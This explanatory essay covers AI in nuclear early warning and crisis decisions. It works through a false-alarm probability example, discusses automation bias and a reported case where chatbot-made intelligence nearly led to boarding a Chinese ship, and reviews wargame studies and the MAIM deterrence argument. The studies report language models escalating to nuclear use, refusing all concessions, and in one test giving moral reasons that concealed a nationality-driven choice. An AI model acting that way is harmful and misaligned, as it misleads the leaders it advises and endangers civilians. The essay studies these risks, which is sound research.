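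Someone must then assess what the event means. A launch may be a test, an accident or the start of a war, and Agahi argues that telling them apart takes political and military context that AI systems may lack. AI could still help an analyst find that context. For example, a quick search through years of reports might show that the same base holds an exercise every autumn. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, and so could affect how leaders read a warning or judge an adversary's intentions. Even an error unrelated to missiles, such as a false report about troop movements, could make a faulty alarm a week later look believable.

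The leader then receives a briefing, probably by telephone, on the apparent attack, the officers' confidence in the warning and the options for responding. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could inform commanders faster but that a person must always make the decision. Software could draft a summary for the briefing or flag conflicting sensor readings, but a short, fluent summary could leave out doubts about the warning. If officers also asked a language model for advice, its behaviour in a crisis would matter, and researchers have begun to test this in simulations.

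No government has announced a plan to let AI order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can give that order, and the crews who receive it check its codes before they act. AI might help keep the communication networks running or spot intruders in them. A software fault could delay a genuine message or, much worse, pass on a false one. The closest precedent for automating launch orders is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could transmit them if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, it still required officers in a bunker to act.

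### A false-alarm calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. On any day, the chance of a real nuclear attack is 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years.

An alarm from such a good sensor sounds conclusive, but it isn't. In a billion days there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

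99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

A second sensor of the same quality changes this completely if its errors are independent. Both sensors would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks. Their false alarms would coincide on only one day in 10 billion, which is 0.1 days in a billion. When both sound together, the chance of an attack is

98 / (98 + 0.1) ≈ 99.9%

Now suppose that the same AI processes the data from both, and that half of all false alarms appear on both as a result. The two sensors would then agree on about 5,000 false alarms, and the chance of an attack is

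98 / (98 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

Officers who believed the sensors were independent would be almost certain of an attack, even though 98 out of 100 such alarms would be false. Much less sharing between the sensors would still make the check unreliable.

| Share of false alarms that appear on both sensors | Chance that a double alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| None, apart from coincidence | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
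| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| Half | 2% |

AI might also reduce false alarms. If it cut them tenfold on each sensor, an alarm on one sensor would mean a 9% chance of attack instead of 1%. Tests of either sensor alone would confirm this improvement. But if half of the remaining false alarms appeared on both sensors, an alarm on both would mean only a 16% chance of attack, far below the 99.9% that two independent sensors gave without AI. Using AI on the satellites and different methods on the radars would keep most of the benefit without causing both to make the same errors.

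The estimated chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose intelligence reports convince officers that the chance of an attack today is 1 in 10,000. They would then conclude from an alarm on a single sensor that the chance is 91%. If the reports are wrong and the chance beforehand is still 1 in 10 million, the correct figure after the alarm remains 1%. Bad intelligence can therefore make a false alarm much more dangerous even when every sensor works as designed.

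Real alarms give officers more information than a yes or no, since they can count the reported missiles, as Petrov did, and watch whether the tracks continue. Governments keep the error rates of their sensors secret, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is most accurate.

### Automation bias

All of this assumes that people will question what the machine reports. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to overlook what it did not flag. These tendencies call for different safeguards, because an officer needs a reason to doubt the screen to avoid accepting a false alarm, but needs another source of information to catch a problem the machine missed. Keating adds that as systems become more automated, they make fewer errors overall, but people account for a larger share of them.

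The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The result suggests a short training course could increase overreliance. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how trained officers would behave under a twelve-minute deadline.

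Evidence from wars is more realistic but harder to interpret. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that early in the Gaza war, soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

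The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a less clear case. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Keating writes that outdated data probably caused the bombing, and that questions remain about the role of Maven, the targeting system made by the American company Palantir. US forces struck 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every minute and a half, though planners had presumably chosen many of them earlier. Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. If old data caused the error, a person who checked the recommendation against the same database would not have caught it.

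Petrov's case differs from most of these cases because he had a separate source of information and a reason to distrust the computer. Modern officers might have neither. Operators get no practice in overruling a system that has been right every day for ten years, and they may never have had to judge a nuclear attack warning before.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

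According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar data) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

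The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. If the chatbot's answer had been pasted into an email, a reader might have asked where it came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question their data, but she thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

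The military prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length from CNN's article, in which two of four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had generated it and discovered the mistake. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on. CNN could not determine what it was really carrying.

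One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", but that is only one person's judgement. In 1993 the United States wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea under American surveillance before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The case shows only that a mistake of this kind can end peacefully. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous.

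The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats on any given day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

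Many outlets carried the story, but they repeated CNN's account rather than confirming it independently. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that CNN's sources also mentioned similar past errors, without saying how many. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate this case and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

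The incident involved intelligence analysis, not nuclear command. No sensor reported a missile, and no one considered using a nuclear weapon. The suspected cargo was nuclear and both countries have nuclear arms, but nuclear weapons would have become relevant only if a boarding had led to fighting and the fighting had escalated a long way. The case matters because leaders use the same kind of report to help decide whether a warning is believable.

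It is also unclear whether the outcome is reassuring. Officials checked the report and stopped the operation, but they checked it only when aircraft were already in the air, and no public account explains why they did. A commander can recall an aircraft but not a ballistic missile. Schuler reports that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. The Pentagon's principles already require military AI to be traceable, but in this case that did not ensure that readers knew how the report had been produced.

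### What promises of human control cover

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an unusual point of agreement between the two governments, but it was a political statement rather than a treaty. It did not define control or give either side a way to check what the other was doing. It also covered only the decision itself, so either country could use AI to detect a missile, judge the enemy's intentions and write the president's briefing without contradicting the statement.

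The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in 2022, when they promised human control and involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and briefing. The promise still allows AI at those stages, and it does not specify how much a person must do to count as involved, so an officer who reads an AI summary and forwards it might qualify.

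The doctrines of Russia, India and Pakistan also give the decision to people. Russia reserves it for the president, India for its civilian political leaders and Pakistan for its National Command Authority. Together with the four governments that have spoken about AI directly, these three make up seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. North Korea and Israel are harder to classify. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system, but it doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch it. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has published no doctrine for them.

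In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A year later it considered a text specifically about AI in nuclear command and communications, which called for human control so that such systems would never start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. More than a hundred countries supported it, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. The United States had made its own promise of human control in 2022, so its vote does not mean it favoured machine control. The vote does suggest that nuclear-armed states would rather make such promises themselves than accept wording from countries without nuclear weapons.

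The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York in spring 2026 was the first since chatbots came into wide use. Governments can use these conferences, normally held every five years, to turn their separate statements into a shared one. But they adopt final documents by consensus, so a single government can block the whole text over an unrelated dispute, as Russia did in 2022 over a passage on a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are also outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

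Even a promise that bound all nine might not have prevented an error like the one with the Chinese ship, since a person asked the chatbot the question, and people read the report and ordered the aircraft into the air. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what meaningful human control amounts to if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that they can't keep up without it. A narrow promise still has some value, because it rules out the one arrangement in which nobody could stop a mistake. To go further, governments would have to specify what information a leader must have and how much time to question it.

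### Better warning or stricter limits

People who favour more AI in early warning can point to many false nuclear alarms that happened without it, including ones caused by sunlight, a training scenario, a cheap chip and an undelivered notice. Software that could detect a faulty sensor, or identify the cause of an odd track within seconds, might have ended some of these alarms sooner. Rejecting AI would also leave the present system's errors in place. The United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications anyway, which gives engineers a chance to build AI in carefully. Military officials also argue that the country must not fall behind, in case it one day has to fight China.

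The most attractive promise of AI in early warning is more time to decide. If officers need six minutes to assess a warning and AI cuts that to three, the president could have three more minutes to think. But no one has to use the minutes that way. Commanders might come to expect a faster answer, or an adversary who knows about the improvement might fear a quicker response and speed up its own. Whether AI gives leaders more time therefore depends on procedures as much as on software. A rule reserving the saved minutes for checking the alarm would help, but no government has published one.

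Advocates of strict limits doubt that anyone can show such a system to be safe enough. Engineers can test a missile detector on thousands of past launches, but not in the first hour of a nuclear war. Some advocates would bar AI only from the launch decision, a limit most governments already accept, while others would keep it out of warning altogether. A middle option is for a state to use AI freely on one warning channel and keep it entirely out of another. In the invented example, that would preserve nearly all the value of the second sensor.

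The evidence for using AI is strongest in tasks where engineers can check its output against known answers, such as recognising a rocket's heat signature or a broken instrument. It is weakest for judging intentions and briefing leaders, because there are few past cases to test against and fluent writing makes errors hard to spot. Public debate concentrates on the order to launch, where no government proposes to use AI, and pays less attention to these earlier stages.

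A government could also depend less on accurate warning by giving up launch on warning. A false alarm is far less dangerous if the plan is to wait for confirmation. Critics reply that an enemy might then destroy the missiles in their silos. Submarines at sea are meant to survive such an attack, though some strategists worry that AI will make them easier to find.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear weapons and the systems around them are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Use would be accidental if, for example, a weapon went off in a fire, inadvertent if a leader ordered a strike because of a false alarm, and unauthorised if someone launched a weapon without authority. The United States carried out such a review in the early 1990s under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick,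 and Congress ordered a new one in 2021.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that campaigns for these reviews, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct them with AI in mind. It argues that AI undermines three assumptions that earlier reviews could rely on: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before they use it. It also says that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

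A review of this kind could look for the weakness in the false-alarm example. Reviewers would trace each warning back through the software to the sensors and check whether two apparently separate channels share a model or training data. They could also feed a false report into an exercise and see how far it travels before someone asks about its source. The ship incident suggests they should include intelligence offices far from any missile silo, because a report from there can reach commanders without anyone labelling it as AI-assisted.

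No public evidence shows how many accidents fail-safe reviews have prevented, and secrecy makes that unlikely to change. Outsiders also can't check whether a government followed a review's advice. Commercial firms drive AI development and may replace a model within months, so a two-year review could end up describing software that nobody uses any more, unless changing the model automatically triggers a new check. A review also protects only against errors in the country that conducts it. When a Norwegian rocket set off a Russian alarm in 1995, Norway's notice of the launch had not reached the radar crews, and no American review would have fixed that.

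## How language models act in simulated nuclear crises

During a crisis, an officer might ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, what an adversary is planning or how to respond. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer would choose which suggestions to pass on, but the model could still affect a leader's decision by leaving out a peaceful option or making a nuclear threat look routine.

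In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warned that people overwhelmed with information might come to follow a model's advice with little thought, in effect leaving the model in charge. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information and make a crisis escalate faster. There is no public record of models advising leaders in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers test them in simulated ones.

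The first two studies of this kind appeared in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, and all five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave a US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models. Of the 21 possible actions, each model chose between 9 and 16 about as often as the experts did.

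### Twenty-one games between nuclear powers

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as leaders in a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

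Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced a planned action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

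Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear action, even an alert, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. Only the player whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

| Share of games in which the model reached this level or a higher one | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
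|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use, such as a strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike on cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and the level of strategic threats in 76%. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond signalling. The 95% may slightly overstate nuclear use, because Payne counted every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats. Players made three such threats when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon.

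The bottom row of the table is also easy to misread, because GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice without choosing it. It chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and an accident turned each into an all-out attack. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. It did so once, on the fourth turn of a game in which each player had been warned that the other was about to strike first.

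GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight that ended after 12 to 20 turns. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one 20-turn game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched tactical nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack based on GPT-5.2's record. Claude did better without a deadline, winning all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

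However, the games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. A game with a deadline might involve an expected nuclear attack or a plot to overthrow the government, while the open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. A cleaner test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

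Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear actions, which included signals and threats. Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

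### The same question asked five times

Jensen's team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, worked with the company Scale AI on a much larger test that used single questions instead of long games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), they put 151 scenarios to eight models. Half concerned escalation, and the rest covered arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons and how to stop other countries from building them. They varied the country the model was advising and the wording of the question, and asked every version five times with the answer options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

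In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of responses that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

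The nuclear share depended heavily on which country the model advised. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The difference may partly reflect real policy, since some nuclear-armed states threaten to use their weapons early in a war, and the researchers don't call it a bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share by at most about eight percentage points.

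A model's answers on escalation also poorly predicted its answers on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A defence ministry that tested models only on escalation could therefore choose one whose treaty advice it would dislike.

A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Some of the disagreement was minor, such as between threatening conventional force and using it. But on 24% of prompts, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others.

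An invented example shows why this matters to someone who asks a model for advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked the same question. An officer who asks once has an 80% chance of never seeing that recommendation and a 20% chance of seeing nothing else. If the officer asks five times, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

An officer who already wants to make a nuclear threat could keep asking the model until it recommended one, then pass on only that answer. The president would receive what looked like an independent recommendation. Automation bias would make this worse, because a president who trusts the system has little reason to ask it again.

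Human advisers change their minds too, and Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to experts, so it is unclear how much disagreement is normal for questions this hard. A user can at least run each question several times and report how the answers varied. Consistent answers can still be bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against treating the results as a ranking of which models are fit to support nuclear decisions.

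### Ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tried two simple remedies in a version of the 2024 game with eight fictional nations. The first was to lower the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38%, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48%.

The second remedy was to add a few lines to the instructions. Requiring the model to write down how it would balance its goals against the risk of provoking others lowered the score by 28%, and requiring it to write about ways to de-escalate lowered it by 57%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%. Having the model write about restraint before it acted apparently worked much better than giving it facts in favor of restraint.

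Nuclear actions were rare even without a remedy, with roughly six in total across ten runs of the game, and the de-escalation instruction eliminated them. Nations still became more aggressive over the 14 days under every remedy, but by the last day their scores were about 40% lower than without one. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control much of the escalation at no cost.

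That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The study tested only one small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs for each setting, and only in a scenario that began without a conflict. It used a model with little safety training to make the test harder, but a larger model might respond differently. It also measured only escalation, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored well, even though advice that never risks escalation could leave an ally undefended.

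Neither remedy fully fixes inconsistent answers. At a low temperature, a model mostly repeats its most likely answer, which doesn't help if that answer is bad. If a short instruction can make a model more cautious, another can make it more aggressive, perhaps without the user intending it.

### Results from newer models

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, shows how easily language models can recommend a nuclear strike. Touchent asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to make a single decision as adviser to the only nuclear-armed country in a conflict. A nuclear strike would guarantee victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions described the task as a strategy game and did not mention civilians or morality.

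In one version, the country was certain to win anyway, so it gained nothing by launching. When asked in English, Opus never recommended a launch in 30 runs. Sonnet recommended one 40% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53% and GPT-5.2 every time. In Japanese, Sonnet's rate fell to zero and Gemini's to 13%, while GPT-5.2's barely changed.

Touchent then kept the question in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. Telling it to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, while the rate was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. An analyst might add an instruction to reason in English just to make the output easier to read. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but can't inspect the training data to check.

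The newest Claude models appear only in an informal test by the writer Fitoussi (2026), *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. In one question, the models had to decide whether to destroy an enemy missile battery when the strike would save 1,000 of their own country's civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. Sonnet gave moral and legal reasons for its choices and never mentioned nationality, so an officer reading those reasons would not have learned that nationality had changed the answer.

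Fitoussi also ran a nuclear game in which Mistral destroyed its opponent even when the opponent had made no threat. The scoring made a nuclear strike the best move whatever the other side did, so the result may show only that the model chose the move that scored highest. It is weak evidence about how newer models would behave in a crisis, but the larger studies are also limited because they used models that their makers have since replaced.

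### Whether the results apply to real crises

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour varied enormously.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, with five possible answers | Under 2% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | A game of up to 40 turns against another nuclear power | 17% of games |
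| Payne, with a deadline | A game of 12 to 20 turns against another nuclear power | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. A model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a long game. With an independent 2% chance on each turn, it would use one in about 20% of games lasting 11 turns, the average for Payne's games with a deadline. That is still far from 100%, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from the situations the models faced. So none of these figures can be used as the chance that GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

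Payne's rules rewarded escalation. A player lost territory if it made a concession while the other side pressed on. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The rules for winning did not count civilian deaths. Some of the stories also encouraged escalation. In one, players read that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another that "all options must be considered".

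The rules can't explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 and Claude played the same alliance scenario, and only the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed calm throughout. But behaviour that all three models shared, such as never conceding, could easily come from the rules. Payne recognises that twenty-one games are too few to measure the differences between models precisely.

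*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that the goals given to AI players affected whether they used nuclear weapons in a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, let the players choose their own aims and describe their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

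They ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the goal, the free choice of moves or chance explains the contrast with Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing one feature at a time. Even if goals turn out to be the cause, that would be only partly reassuring, because Rivera and colleagues expected people who used models in real crises to give them goals too.

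Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the text the models were trained on. Classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length but offer little on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible and compatible with League and Dawson's, since a goal could prompt a model to draw on text about winning.

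A fixed list of options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. When they did, they usually proposed a mixture of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, so the original list was incomplete but not badly misleading. Payne's list had a more important omission, because players could each withdraw but had no way to agree that both would. The Cuban missile crisis ended with such a trade, in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and the United States quietly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

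### The missing human comparison

Few studies compare language models with people, which is necessary to show that the models are "more aggressive than people". Lamparth and colleagues make the most direct comparison, but their game had no nuclear options and the results were mixed. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two were more willing to let an AI weapon choose targets. The models also failed to imitate different kinds of people. Describing every player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the simulated team's decisions.

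*Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a similar weakness in its AI adversary, which acted so rationally that it could understate the effects of a leader's psychology or unstable politics at home. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a dispute over Greenland with records of how governments behaved in crises between 1945 and 2015. Those records contain no nuclear attack, so they can't show how people behave once nuclear weapons are in use.

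Panda and Reddie argue that games between models show how models behave, not how human leaders would fight. This is a serious objection to using the games to predict a war, but it matters less when an official is deciding whether to trust a model as an adviser, because the official then needs to know how the model behaves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames can expose faults in a model that might influence decisions, but that passing one does not show the model is safe to use. Matlin would require a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check, before anyone used a wargame with language models to inform planning or a response to a crisis.

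None of these studies tested how a model's advice affects a person's decisions. An experienced officer might dismiss a suggestion to threaten nuclear use, or might start to treat it as a normal option after seeing it repeatedly. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together, and asking experts the same questions as the models. Researchers could give one group of officers a model's advice in a simulated crisis, give another group none, and compare how often each group escalates.

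## How competition over AI could lead to war

AI could help cause a war even if every system worked as its makers intended. A government might attack a rival, build more weapons or give a machine control of its weapons because of what it expects AI to do, even if that expectation turns out to be wrong. These expectations mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks.

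### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be in a weaker position later. Competition over AI could lead to one if a state's leaders believed that advanced AI would give its first owner lasting dominance, that a rival was close to building it, that an attack would stop the rival or delay it for years, and that the rival's dominance would be worse than the war an attack might start.

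A simple inequality shows how the last two beliefs interact. Suppose an attack would lower the chance of the rival's dominance by s and raise the chance of nuclear war by w. If D is the harm from the rival's dominance and N the harm from nuclear war, an attack looks worthwhile when

s × D > w × N

A leader who thought a rival's dominance as bad as nuclear war would attack whenever the chance of preventing that dominance was larger than the added chance of nuclear war. Another leader might think dominance a tenth as bad as nuclear war, and expect an attack to raise the chance of war by ten percentage points. That leader would gain nothing even from an attack that was certain to work.

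Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it. China now has nuclear weapons too, so an attack by either country on the other's AI projects would carry a much higher risk of war than Israel's strikes did.

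In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They didn't give a numerical estimate, and other researchers consider the danger far greater. Burdette and Demelash also judged that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology could do and might have the stronger forces, while a state that was behind would have to risk war based on a prediction.

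According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could lead leaders to attack because they can't rule out the worst, or to hold back because they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. The newsletter Import AI notes an implication of RAND's research. If leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to launch a preventive attack, explaining to them how powerful AI may become could make such an attack more likely.

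Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors usually have good reasons to hide their progress.

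### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of attacks on AI projects could keep the peace. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because either could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligent AI because it would expect its rivals to derail the project through covert sabotage, cyberattack or physical attack.

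The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects that, it will sabotage American projects to prevent it.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

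Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all three are true, and that deterrence works, is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

The chance that the first two are true and the third is false is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 15%

In that case, China sabotages American projects and the United States refuses to back down, which could start a war. In the remaining 51% of cases, China doesn't act. Anyone who makes the first two claims in support of MAIM therefore also describes a path to war, and only the third claim determines which of the two outcomes follows.

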